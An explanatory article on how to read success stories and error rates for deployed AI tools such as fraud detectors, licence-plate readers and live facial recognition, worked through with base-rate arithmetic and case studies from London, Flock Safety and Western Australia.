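# Success stories and error rates in the evidence for deployed AI tools

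## What a success story leaves uncounted

Police forces, hospitals and public offices use AI tools to pick out a few cases from a great many. Such a tool scores each scan, benefit claim or face passing a camera, and raises an alert on those that score highest. A member of staff then decides what to do about the alert. *Deployment evidence* is information about how a tool performs in real use, rather than in a laboratory test or a demonstration. It includes success stories, which are single cases where the tool found what its owner bought it to find, as well as agencies' own counts, audits, trials and databases of reported failures. These sources differ a good deal in what they can establish, mostly because of simple arithmetic about two kinds of error, false alerts and missed cases.

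### One story, four cells

In a hypothetical example, a city's housing office handles 100,000 benefit claims a year and buys a tool that flags possible fraud. The tool flags a landlord's claim, an investigator visits the address and finds that the eleven tenants on the form don't exist, and the office issues a press release about the case.

Each of the year's claims belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether the tool flagged it and whether it was fraudulent. The landlord's case goes in the top-left cell, which holds the fraudulent claims that the tool flagged.

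| | Fraud present | Fraud absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | At least 1 | Unknown |
| **Not flagged** | Unknown | Unknown |

So the press release shows that one cell is not empty and gives no information about the other three. Even a broken tool would probably catch at least one fraud. Suppose 100 of the year's claims are fraudulent and the tool flags one claim in a hundred at random. The chance that it misses all 100 frauds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A tool with no skill would then have about a 63% chance of producing at least one true success story in its first year, and an office with five times as many claims would almost certainly have one.

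Now suppose that somebody could see the truth about every claim, and that the tool (a working one this time) had the following year:

| | Fraud present | Fraud absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The 999 *false positives* are cases the tool flags even though the thing it looks for is absent. The 10 *misses*, or false negatives, are cases where the thing is present but the tool does not flag it. Four rates follow from the table.

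| Rate | Meaning | In this year |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases in which the thing is really present | 100 / 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | Share of the cases really present that the tool flags | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | False positives divided by all cases in which the thing is absent | 999 / 99,900 = 1% |
| False discovery rate | False positives divided by all alerts | 999 / 1,089 = 92% |

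People often confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate, understandably, since both have the same 999 households in the numerator. An honest claimant who wonders how likely the tool is to flag her needs the false positive rate. An investigator with a flagged file needs the false discovery rate, which is the chance that this alert is wrong. Medical writers usually report its complement, the share of alerts that are right, as the "positive predictive value", which computer scientists call "precision".

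These figures all depend on the *threshold*, the score above which the tool raises an alert. Suppose the office raises the threshold, so that sensitivity drops to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.1%. The tool now flags 60 real frauds and about 100 honest claims. About 38% of its alerts are right, up from 8%, but it misses 40 frauds instead of 10. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, explains why no threshold eliminates both errors. If both kinds of case can produce the same score, moving the threshold only trades false positives against misses. A vendor's brochure should not pair a sensitivity measured at one threshold with a false positive rate measured at another, since no buyer can have both at once.

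The table also requires a known *ground truth*, the best available finding of what was really the case, reached independently of the tool. In the housing office, that is the investigator's verdict. Medicine used to call it the "gold standard", but doubts about such standards have led many writers to prefer the more modest "reference standard", as Trevethan (2017) recounts in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, likewise says that for software that reads invoices and bank statements, the reference answer is itself a measurement, and two careful people may disagree about it. The finding can also fail to be independent of the tool. An investigator who knows that the tool gave a claim a very high score may look harder for fraud, or accept thinner proof of it. *Artificial Intelligence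 for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a clinical example in which a molecular test is both an input to the AI model and part of the standard for judging it.

### How often an alert is right

The share of right alerts follows from three of the rates. Write *p* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *N* for the number of cases. The thing is present in *pN* cases and the tool flags a share *s* of them, which makes *spN* right alerts. It is absent in the other (1 − *p*)*N* cases, and the tool flags a share *f* of those, which makes *f*(1 − *p*)*N* false ones. Divide the right alerts by all alerts, and *N* cancels:

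$$\text{chance that an alert is right} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. For the housing tool, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01. If one claim in ten is fraudulent (*p* = 0.1), the formula gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009), so about 91% of alerts are right. If one claim in a thousand is fraudulent (*p* = 0.001), it gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), so about 8% of alerts are right. Both offices use the same software and threshold, so the difference comes from how common fraud is among their claimants.

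For this tool, false alerts outnumber correct ones once fewer than about one case in 91 is real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives a hypothetical defence against deepfake callers the same two rates and considers rarer attacks. If one call in ten thousand is an attack, under 1% of the defence's interventions stop a real attack. If one call in a thousand is an attack, 8% do, and a stronger defence with a tenth of the false positives raises that share to 47%. Catching every attack without reducing false positives would raise it only to 9%, because the false alerts come from the huge number of calls where nothing is wrong. Police who scan crowds for a handful of wanted people, as in London and on the railways, also work where real cases are this rare.

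A vendor might call the housing tool "99% accurate" while a critic calls it "wrong nine times in ten", and both would be right. The vendor is using accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, which in the year above was (90 + 98,901) / 100,000, or 99.0%. The critic is counting only the alerts, and 999 of those 1,089 were false. Accuracy is high mainly because nearly all claims are honest and the tool flags few of them. A tool that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. Accuracy can also fall when alerts become more reliable. In the office where a tenth of claims are fraudulent, alerts are eleven times as likely to be right, but accuracy is slightly lower, at 98.1%. Ho and colleagues ask that anyone who advertises a figure like "99% accurate" state the base rate and the operating point behind it, which seems the least a buyer should accept.

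"The tool flags 90% of frauds" can be misread as "90% of flagged claims are frauds". Trevethan calls this mistake confusion of the inverse, and illustrates it with a dog. A dog probably has four legs, but an animal with four legs is probably not a dog. The mistake is an old one, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the name "base-rate fallacy" to a 1980 article by Bar-Hillel. Training offers limited protection. According to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, studies have repeatedly found that most physicians cannot work out the chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease. Presenting the problem as counts of people helps, but most answers are still wrong. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial with medical and psychology students, 36% of answers were correct when the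 problem used counts of people, against 22% when it used odds and likelihood ratios.

The formula also treats *s* and *f* as fixed while *p* varies, but in practice all three can change together. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* points out that sensitivity and the false positive rate shift with the mix of cases. If a tool does well on flagrant frauds but badly on subtle ones, an office that mostly sees subtle ones will not get the advertised 90%. The formula gives a buyer the right order of magnitude, but an exact figure requires rates from the buyer's own cases.

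### What following up the alerts cannot reveal

Suppose the housing office investigates all 1,089 alerts and finds that 90 were right and 999 were wrong. It now knows the tool's false discovery rate exactly, but it has opened none of the 98,911 claims that the tool let through. Checking only the cases a tool flags is called *partial verification*, and it leaves the tool's misses uncounted.

In the invented year there were 10 frauds among the unflagged claims, and sensitivity was 90%. Had there been 1,000, sensitivity would have been 90 / 1,090, about 8%. The office would still have seen the same alerts, caught the same 90 people and issued the same press release about the landlord. It could not have learned how many frauds it had missed by doing more work on the 1,089 flagged files. The false positive rate would have barely changed (1.01% instead of 1.00%), because about a thousand more frauds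 make little difference to the number of honest claims. An agency that follows up its alerts can therefore give a fair account of its false alarms without knowing how many frauds it missed.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among researchers who use algorithms to find patients in hospital records. The researchers read all the charts the algorithm flags, because there are few of them, but they read only a small subset or none of the thousands it leaves unflagged, which include every patient it missed. Many studies then leave sensitivity out, or estimate it from whichever unflagged charts were available.

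A few convenient checks can mislead more than no check at all. Cronin and Vickers (2008) show how with an invented cancer scan in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if cancer is equally common among the patients without biopsies in each group, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, and the sensitivity is 57%. This corrected figure is also unreliable. If the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found 2 cancers instead of 5, the estimate would have been 77%, and if they had found 1, it would have been 87%. Because a single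 patient in 500 can move the estimate by ten points, measuring misses reliably takes a large, planned sample of unflagged cases.

Sometimes a study has no way to count the cases a test or tool missed. *Newborn screening for Tyrosinemia type 1 using succinylacetone*, a review of tests for a rare inherited disease, could not calculate sensitivity from the screening programmes it covered, because nobody had followed up the babies who screened negative. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could not estimate how many AI-written essays its detection software missed, because only the applicants knew who had used AI.

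Misses also tend to be *silent failures*, errors that trigger no alarm or complaint when they happen. A household whose payments stop because of a false positive has every reason to call the office, but a successful fraudster won't call. If the office waits for problems to be reported, it will hear of some false positives and almost no misses, and the tool's only fault will seem to be that it flags too many people.

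### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A vendor may offer a clean record, which sounds better than a success story. Suppose the vendor runs the housing tool on 30 past claims that investigators had already proved fraudulent, and the tool flags all 30. Its observed miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate could still be considerable.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the *rule of three* to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. If there are no errors in *n* independent cases, the true error rate could still be up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the vendor's 30 frauds that is 3/30, so the tool may miss as many as one fraud in ten.

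The rule comes from asking how often the tool could miss and still pass the test by luck. If its true miss rate is *r*, the chance of no miss in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *r* gives a value very close to 3/*n* once *n* passes about 30. Lonkar gives the exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems, lists 29 trials without an error to support an error rate below 10%, 299 for a rate below 1%, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. The housing office has 100 frauds a year, so to support a miss rate under 1% it would need about three years of frauds, all identified by other means and all flagged by the tool.

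Those numbers are valid only if the cases are independent and resemble the ones the tool will be used on. Lonkar warns that invoices from a single supplier's template are not separate trials, since software that can read one can probably read them all. If the vendor's 30 frauds all came from one gang using the same forged lease, they count for little more than one case. If the vendor picked them because the tool did well on them, the rule does not apply at all.

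It also matters whether anyone looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of drug trials to ask how thorough the search for harm was before drawing conclusions from a report that none occurred. In the rule of three, *n* is the number of cases that somebody checked. If a housing office has opened none of the 98,911 claims its tool left unflagged, its *n* is zero and the rule puts no upper limit on the misses, even if the office sincerely says it knows of no missed fraud.

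## Success stories told by vendors and agencies

In February 2026 the chief executive of Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose cameras read number plates for the police, wrote that he had just spoken to a local detective who solved 35 homicides in a year using Flock. If the detective's count is right, plate readers sometimes help to solve murders, which is useful for a city to know when it is considering buying them. But the city still doesn't know how many of the 35 the detective would have solved without Flock, or how many other searches didn't help.

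*Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (Atlanta Community Press Collective, 2026) compares the detective's story with the figures that the city's police send to the FBI. The police cleared 53.4% of homicides in 2021, usually by arresting someone, and 48.0% in 2025, the year of the detective's story. The police chief has given 77.55% for 2025, and his department did not respond when the Collective's reporters asked about the gap. The cameras might still be useful, since the rate could have fallen further without them, but someone who heard only about the 35 solved cases would not know that it had fallen.

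### How a true story can mislead

Sellers naturally pick their best case, and they can also pick the best months. Flock advertised a 70% fall in crime in San Marino, a small, wealthy town near Los Angeles where it installed cameras in June 2020. A 2024 Forbes article, *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City*, traced the claim to January to May 2021, when the town had 7 residential burglaries, down from 32 in the same months of 2020. Annual burglaries rose from 60 in 2019 to 63 in 2023. The town's police chief, who finds the cameras helpful, told Forbes that the 70% claim wasn't accurate. Flock also quoted a 43% fall in crime between 2018 and 2020 for a neighbourhood in Dayton, Ohio, although its cameras only arrived there in March 2020. A Flock spokesman said the company publishes such cases to show how different towns use the technology, and does not claim that a big city would match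 San Marino.

A vendor can easily find success stories when nobody counts how many places tried the product. Flock had cameras in about 4,000 American communities at the time. If burglaries halved in one in a hundred of those communities for reasons unrelated to the cameras, the company would have 40 success stories to advertise.

A success story also leaves out what would have happened anyway. If a camera spots a wanted man on Monday and officers would have found him at home on Tuesday, the camera has brought his arrest forward by one day. Arrests are also an output, something the police do, and they can rise without improving the outcomes the public wants, such as fewer assaults. Finally, if crime is falling everywhere, a tool will look effective wherever its owner installs it. The Metropolitan Police's pilot in Croydon raises all of these problems, and the force has published enough about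 it to examine them.

### The Croydon pilot

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and alerts nearby officers when one seems to match. London's Metropolitan Police usually run it from vans, but from October 2025 to March 2026 they used cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street, in south London. In *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, the force reported 173 arrests in 24 operations and one false alert among more than 470,000 people who walked past. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier. In June 2026 the force's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, cited these results in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* and said of the technology that "it works". The force promised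 fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by December.

| Claim | What the police counted | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| An arrest every 35 minutes | Arrests, and the time the cameras were on | That officers would not have caught these people otherwise |
| One false alert | Alerts that officers found to be wrong | That the cameras missed few wanted people |
| Crime down 10.5% | Recorded offences in two six-month periods | That the cameras caused the fall |

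The false-alert figure is impressive. The force gave no total for alerts, but if each arrest followed its own correct alert, at most one alert in 174 was wrong, a false discovery rate below 0.6%. The figure doesn't measure how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, in Biometric Update, reports that the force deletes each watchlist straight after the operation and also deletes images of faces that match nobody. These are sensible privacy rules, but they leave no way to check for misses afterwards.

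"One arrest every 35 minutes" counts only the time the cameras were switched on, which was about 100 hours for 173 arrests, or about 2% of the six months. Over the full six months, the police made about one arrest a day. The rate also depends heavily on the place and the watchlist. British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, scanned more than half a million faces in their own London trial, with one false alert and no arrests (Carter, 2026, *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*). Croydon had crowds of similar size and the same number of false alerts, so a buyer who had heard only about Croydon would expect far too many arrests.

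The force illustrated the 173 arrests with three examples: a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years, a rape suspect and a man wanted for voyeurism. The full list was more mixed and included 37 arrests for breaches of court-imposed conditions. At the halfway point, the Metropolitan Police reported in *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* that a third of arrests were for offences of violence against women and girls. Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, argues in her critical account *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that police mainly use the technology to arrest people for theft. Both may be right, since her claim is about London as a whole and not just the Croydon pilot.

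The force also reported charges and cautions. Officers had arrested 249 people in Croydon through facial recognition since the start of 2024, and 193 of them (78%) had been charged or cautioned by January 2026. *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026), an article on the local news site Inside Croydon, concluded that in the other cases the cameras had not identified a criminal. That is too harsh, because the cameras only have to recognise a face, and they may do so correctly even if prosecutors later drop the case or haven't yet decided on it. But the number of charges doesn't measure how many crimes were prevented, which is the outcome people care about.

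Only the 10.5% figure relates to that outcome, and it is the weakest one. In January the force wrote that the pilot "has helped drive down crime". Its final results reported a 21% fall in offences against women and girls, but Police Professional noted in *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) that the force had offered no evidence directly linking that fall to facial recognition.

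The force did at least compare the same months of two years, which removes seasonal effects. Those effects can reverse a result. In a study of police roadblocks with plate readers in Buffalo, New York, described in the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, violent crime fell in a simple before-and-after comparison but rose once the researchers adjusted for the time of year.

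But crime was falling in the rest of London too. Greater London Authority figures show a 3% drop in all recorded offences in the year to March 2026, which would make Croydon's fall about seven points larger than the city's. Theft from the person, robbery, vehicle crime and similar offences fell faster, by 14% across London in the year to June. *Neighbourhood crime significantly falls in London, after Met boosts local policing* credits local policing for that fall. *London's mayor says falling crime shows the city is safe* (Lawless, 2026) reports that these offences fell by more than a third in Westminster, which was still waiting for its fixed cameras. These figures aren't directly comparable with Croydon's, because they cover other offences and slightly different months, and facial recognition vans did visit Westminster, but a fall of a tenth was not unusual in London that year.

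The choice of Croydon could also make the cameras look more effective than they were. The force picked it because it was a crime hotspot and because earlier deployments there had gone well. A place's crime count in any one year depends partly on its usual level and partly on luck, so the places with the highest counts tend to be ones that had bad luck. The next year their luck is usually closer to average and the count drops, which is called *regression to the mean*. Imagine 20 town centres that each average 1,000 crimes per half-year, where luck typically moves the count by about 80 either way. The worst of the 20 will probably record about 1,150. If the police then install cameras there, they should expect about 1,000 the next year, a fall of 13%, even if the cameras have no effect. The expected fall is smaller if Croydon is a hotspot every year, as it may well be. Several earlier years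 of figures for the same streets would show how much the count normally varies.

Police also used facial recognition in the year before the pilot. Most of those 249 arrests came from van deployments before October 2025, so the 10.5% compares one form of the technology with another. Each operation also brought specialist officers and neighbourhood teams onto the high street, and their presence alone may have deterred some offenders. Comparing the high street with a few similar town centres without the cameras, chosen in advance, would have reduced most of these doubts. The force had promised in January to evaluate the pilot's effectiveness, but the results it published in May included no comparison area.

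### London's murder rate

Rowley has also given facial recognition some of the credit for London's lowest homicide rate on record. The city had 97 homicides in 2025, down from 109 the year before. The Independent, in *London's homicide rates hit record low*, reported that he attributed the record low to "relentless work", including more arrests, targeted action against dangerous criminals and technology such as live facial recognition.

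Facial recognition may have contributed to the fall in London's homicides. Police there made 1,135 arrests with it in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, and one of those people might otherwise have killed someone. But the homicide count isn't enough to establish this, because in a city with about 100 homicides a year, the difference between two years is typically about 14 by chance alone, so chance could explain a fall of 12. The longer decline is harder to attribute to chance, but homicides also fell in places that had no such cameras. Police in England and Wales recorded 518 homicides in the year to June 2025, 27% fewer than in 2019/20, as Newswav's *Met boss hits out at Trump's claims about London crime* reports. Murder also fell in 2025 in the United States, where Flock Safety described the national drop in violent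 crime as in line with its own estimates.

### Flock and a tenth of American crime

With those estimates, Flock tried to go beyond individual success stories. The company announced in *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (February 2024) that its products help solve 700,000 crimes a year.

Flock Safety explains how it estimated the number of crimes solved with its cameras in *How many crimes do automated license plate readers (ALPRs) solve, anyway*. In spring 2023 it asked its police customers how many crimes they had solved with the cameras. It kept the 123 replies with enough detail, combined them with FBI data, and used regression to find which features of an agency were associated with more solved crimes. It then applied the result to all its customers and added up the estimates.

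Forbes showed the paper to six criminal justice academics, and all six objected to its conclusions. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist, compared it to predicting an election by polling one's friends, since Flock's customers are not a random sample. Flock had advertised oversight by two outside academics. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, had praised the company's approach in the announcement that SecurityInformed carried. 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* reports that, a month later, he said he would have done things "much differently" and that police departments' records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics.

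Flock kept the claim on its website and produced a larger survey. In *How Effective Is Flock* (2026), the company reasonably complains that debate about police technology relies too much on anecdotes. It estimates that its products assisted in 20% of the cases that police cleared in 2025 in the places it serves. The figure is based on 307 agencies' estimates of their own percentages. Flock weighted the answers by each agency's actual caseload, but they are still guesses. The company calls the survey's national totals "directional estimates".

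The new figure is also hard to reconcile with the old one. Flock says that the places it serves account for a little over 40% of national crime, and that most reported crimes go unsolved. A fifth of the solved cases in those places is therefore at most roughly 4% of all reported crime in the country. That is well below the earlier 10%, even though Flock has gained customers since 2024.

Both surveys count cases in which Flock was involved, which can include cases where the cameras made no difference. In the 2026 survey, 42% of agencies reported that Flock played a part in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Later that summer, criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams described in City Journal a study of what changed after agencies installed plate readers. They compared 216 of these agencies with about 1,800 others. The cameras did not detectably increase the share of stolen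 cars that owners got back, probably because most recovered cars are found abandoned or crashed, or are found by their owners.

The researchers found that vehicle thefts fell by about 11% in the first year relative to the comparison agencies, while other property crime did not fall as much. Clearances of vehicle theft rose by about 16%, but the rise began before the cameras were switched on, so the cameras can't explain all of it. Flock supplied the installation dates and says in *Independent Study* (2026) that it neither funded the work nor shaped the results. The 11% drop covers only one type of crime, but it is much better evidence that the cameras do some good than the claim about a tenth of all American crime.

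### Accuracy claims that regulators tested

Regulators can ask vendors for evidence behind the numbers they advertise. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Workado, a company that sold software for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy without proof (*Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI*, 2025). Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy, but its model was trained to classify academic writing. The model correctly identified other kinds of AI-written text about 53% of the time.

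An official at the FTC said that the product did no better than a coin toss. But the 53% is a sensitivity, since it covers only text that AI wrote. A detector that catches 53% of AI text and almost never flags human writing would be far better than a coin toss. Judging Workado's detector would also require its false positive rate on the same sort of text. Either way, 53% was far below what customers had paid for. *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, dates the final order to 28 August 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

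In 2024, US authorities challenged two vendors' claims about accuracy. The FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI security scanners to schools and stadiums, of overstating how well its scanners detect weapons without flagging harmless belongings. One school's scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. The attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries, which the attorney general considered probably inaccurate, though the company denied wrongdoing. Supporting such a rate would take about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors, according to the rule of three.

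### When one success is worth many errors

Defenders of these tools have a good reply to most of these criticisms. In January 2025, cameras on a police van in south London flagged a registered sex offender. Officers found him with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order, and he went to prison for two years. An ordinary patrol would probably have walked past him. If a tool sometimes prevents something that serious, and each mistake means a two-minute conversation for an innocent person, then a great many mistakes may be acceptable.

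The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it can be written as a sum. Let *T* be the number of true alerts and *b* the average benefit of one, *F* the number of false alerts and *c* the cost of one, *M* the number of misses and *d* the cost of any false reassurance from each, and *R* the cost of running the system. Then

$$\text{net benefit} = Tb - Fc - Md - R$$

Leaving aside misses and running costs, the tool is worth having if *b*/*c*, the benefit of a true alert divided by the cost of a false one, is greater than *F*/*T*, the number of false alerts per true alert. The housing office's fraud detector raised 999 false alerts and 90 true ones. Although more than nine in ten of its alerts were wrong, it is worth having if catching a fraud is worth more than the cost of about 11 needless investigations.

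But this calculation requires the counts that a success story leaves out. Suppose that one rescue is worth 1,000 mistaken stops. The public then benefits greatly if the police make 200 mistaken stops for each rescue, but is much worse off if they make 5,000. The benefit *b* must also include only the gain over what would have happened without the tool. If officers would soon have found nine in ten of the people they arrest, *b* may be only a tenth of what it seems.

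The harm from a false alert depends on what officers do next. In Croydon they had a brief conversation. In Sherwood, Arkansas, a misread plate led officers to hold a couple at gunpoint with their six-week-old baby in the back seat, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026). A miss does no extra harm if everyone behaves as they would have without the tool, but it does when people become less careful, as a school might if it trusts a scanner to find every knife.

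Croydon had one false alert against 173 arrests, so false alerts barely affect whether the cameras there are worth using. That depends on how much each arrest added to what ordinary policing would have achieved, and on whether that gain justifies the officers' time and the scanning of 470,000 faces. For plate readers, Mourtgos and Adams have estimated part of the benefit, but they did not measure the drawbacks, which include misuse by police. A small-town police chief in Georgia, for example, ran his ex-girlfriend's plates about 600 times.

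## Agencies' own counts from live facial recognition

Weighing a tool's benefits against its errors requires counts of both, and few agencies publish them. Police forces that use live facial recognition are an exception. After each deployment, London's Metropolitan Police publish the number of faces scanned, alerts and false alerts, along with the size of the watchlist and the match threshold. Several other British forces publish similar logs, and an Australian force has released totals from its trial. But the logs omit misses, in which someone on the watchlist passes the cameras without triggering an alert. The error rate can also differ more than a thousandfold depending on whether false alerts are divided by all alerts or by all faces scanned.

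### From a face to an alert

Before a deployment, officers draw up a watchlist of photographs, most taken in custody. It may include people wanted by the police or the courts, people under court-imposed conditions, and missing people. Software converts each photograph into a set of numbers that describes the face. When somebody walks past the camera, the software does the same with their face and scores how closely it resembles each face on the list. A score at or above the threshold raises an alert. According to British Transport Police, an officer then compares the camera image with the person and decides whether to speak to them.

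Live facial recognition matches are unusually easy to check. An officer can often find out within minutes whether the person in front of her is on the watchlist, while an investigator may need months to decide whether a benefit claim was fraudulent.

### Ten errors in three million faces

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces and received 2,077 alerts. Ten alerts were false, and officers made 962 arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is the share of scanned faces that triggered a false alert. Of the 2,077 alerts, 0.48% were false.

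About one passer-by in 315,000 sets off a false alert, and about one alert in 208 is wrong. The first figure is roughly the false positive rate, because almost nobody in a crowd is on the watchlist, and the second is the false discovery rate. Both are low, but if a force publishes only the first, its officers don't have the rate they need to judge how likely an alert is to be wrong.

On 9 January 2026, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition in North End, Croydon's main shopping street, with 17,909 faces on the watchlist. According to the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the cameras scanned 7,720 faces and raised nine alerts, one of them false, and officers made six arrests. The false alert was probably the only one in the Croydon pilot. The log gives the day's false alert rate as 0.01%, which is a share of faces scanned, but 11% of the alerts were false. A single day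 is too short to judge the system by either measure. From January to mid-October, the log's entries total about 2,880 alerts, 17 of them false, from 4.65 million faces scanned. That is 0.6% of alerts and one in 274,000 faces, much the same as the year before.

The force follows national guidance in dividing by faces. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police in England and Wales, defines the false alert rate as a share of everyone who passes the camera, and suggests keeping it at 0.1% or less. This limit is very loose. The Metropolitan Police could have had 3,147 false alerts that year and still met it. With the same 2,067 correct alerts, six in ten of its alerts would have been wrong.

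The term "false alert rate" is also easy to misread as the share of alerts that are false. In their answers to public questions, British Transport Police describe the Metropolitan Police's experience as "approximately 1 in 230,000 recognitions being incorrect". But a recognition is an alert, and the Metropolitan Police had only 2,077 alerts in a year, so the figure makes sense only as a rate per face scanned.

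Critics have usually measured error as the share of alerts that were false. In 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch put the Metropolitan Police's failure rate at 98%, according to ITPro's *Facial recognition technology is "dangerously inaccurate"*. A University of Essex study of the force's trials between 2016 and 2019 found the system wrong 81% of the time, according to Pacific Standard's *What Can We Learn From a Flawed Live Facial Recognition Experiment?*. South East Londoner reports that the rate, by the same measure, fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure may reflect very few alerts (seven false ones out of eight would give it), but the improvement is too large to dismiss. It is odd that the force advertises a different measure when it now does well by the one its critics use.

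### One alert on the railway

In February 2026, British Transport Police began a six-month trial of live facial recognition at London railway stations. By late June, the force had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received only one alert, which was false, making the false discovery rate 100%, according to figures in Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The group called the figures "laughable". By the end of the trial, the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces and spent £320,000, but the technology had led to no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

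Yet the software raised false alerts about as rarely on the railway as on London's streets. At the Metropolitan Police's 2026 rates, scanning 330,000 faces would have produced about one false alert and about 200 correct ones. The railway scans produced one false alert and no correct ones. When no alert is correct, the false discovery rate is 100%, however rarely the software flags innocent people.

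The comparison assumes that both forces run the same system, and they very nearly do. British Transport Police use NEC's NeoFace M40 algorithm at a threshold of 0.64. The Metropolitan Police commissioned tests of the same algorithm with South Wales Police, and every row of the Met's 2026 log shows a threshold of 0.64. The log doesn't include the algorithm's version, so the two forces may have been running different ones.

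The watchlists differed far more. The Metropolitan Police's list usually held 17,000 to 18,700 faces. The railway list covered only people of interest to British Transport Police, used only that force's own custody photographs, and focused on serious offences. Perhaps hardly anyone on it walked through those stations while the cameras were on, which would put the base rate close to zero. The trial therefore doesn't show that the algorithm is bad at recognising faces, though it is fair to ask why the force spent £320,000 looking for people who were so unlikely to come past.

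### Nine errors in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia ran a trial from June to October 2026, also with NEC as the vendor. The Guardian reported on 2 November that they had scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and had nine incorrect alerts, which the police described as an error rate of 0.00065%. Bill Rowlings, chief executive of Civil Liberties Australia, accused them of "severely gilding the lily", according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). He argued that the true error rate would emerge only in court, and that it would be 50% if half of the 122 arrests did not lead to convictions.

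Rowlings is right that the police chose a flattering denominator, but his own measure, the conviction rate, is worse. Like the charge figures from Croydon, it doesn't show whether the system identified the right person. It also leaves out everyone the police stopped but did not arrest, including all nine people the system misidentified.

Neither side used the total number of alerts, which the Guardian's story gave only for three deployments at the Perth Royal Show. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* lists 292 alerts for the whole trial. So 3.1% of alerts were false, which is about five times London's rate, though still low.

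The false discovery rate also depends on whom the police put on the list. Half of those alerts, 146, were for registered sex offenders, whom officers then spoke to. If the police had left them off the list and still had nine errors, about 6% of alerts would have been false instead of 3%. A force can therefore halve its false discovery rate without better software by adding people who are likely to walk past.

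| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 315,000 | 0.48% |
| London streets, Jan to Oct 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,880 | 17 | 1 in 274,000 | 0.6% |
| London stations, Feb to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |
| Western Australia, June to Oct 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% |

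The error rates of these deployments differ by a factor of about 200 when measured as a share of alerts, but by a factor of about two when measured as a share of faces. Much of the smaller difference could be luck, because there were so few errors.

### How reliable the counts are

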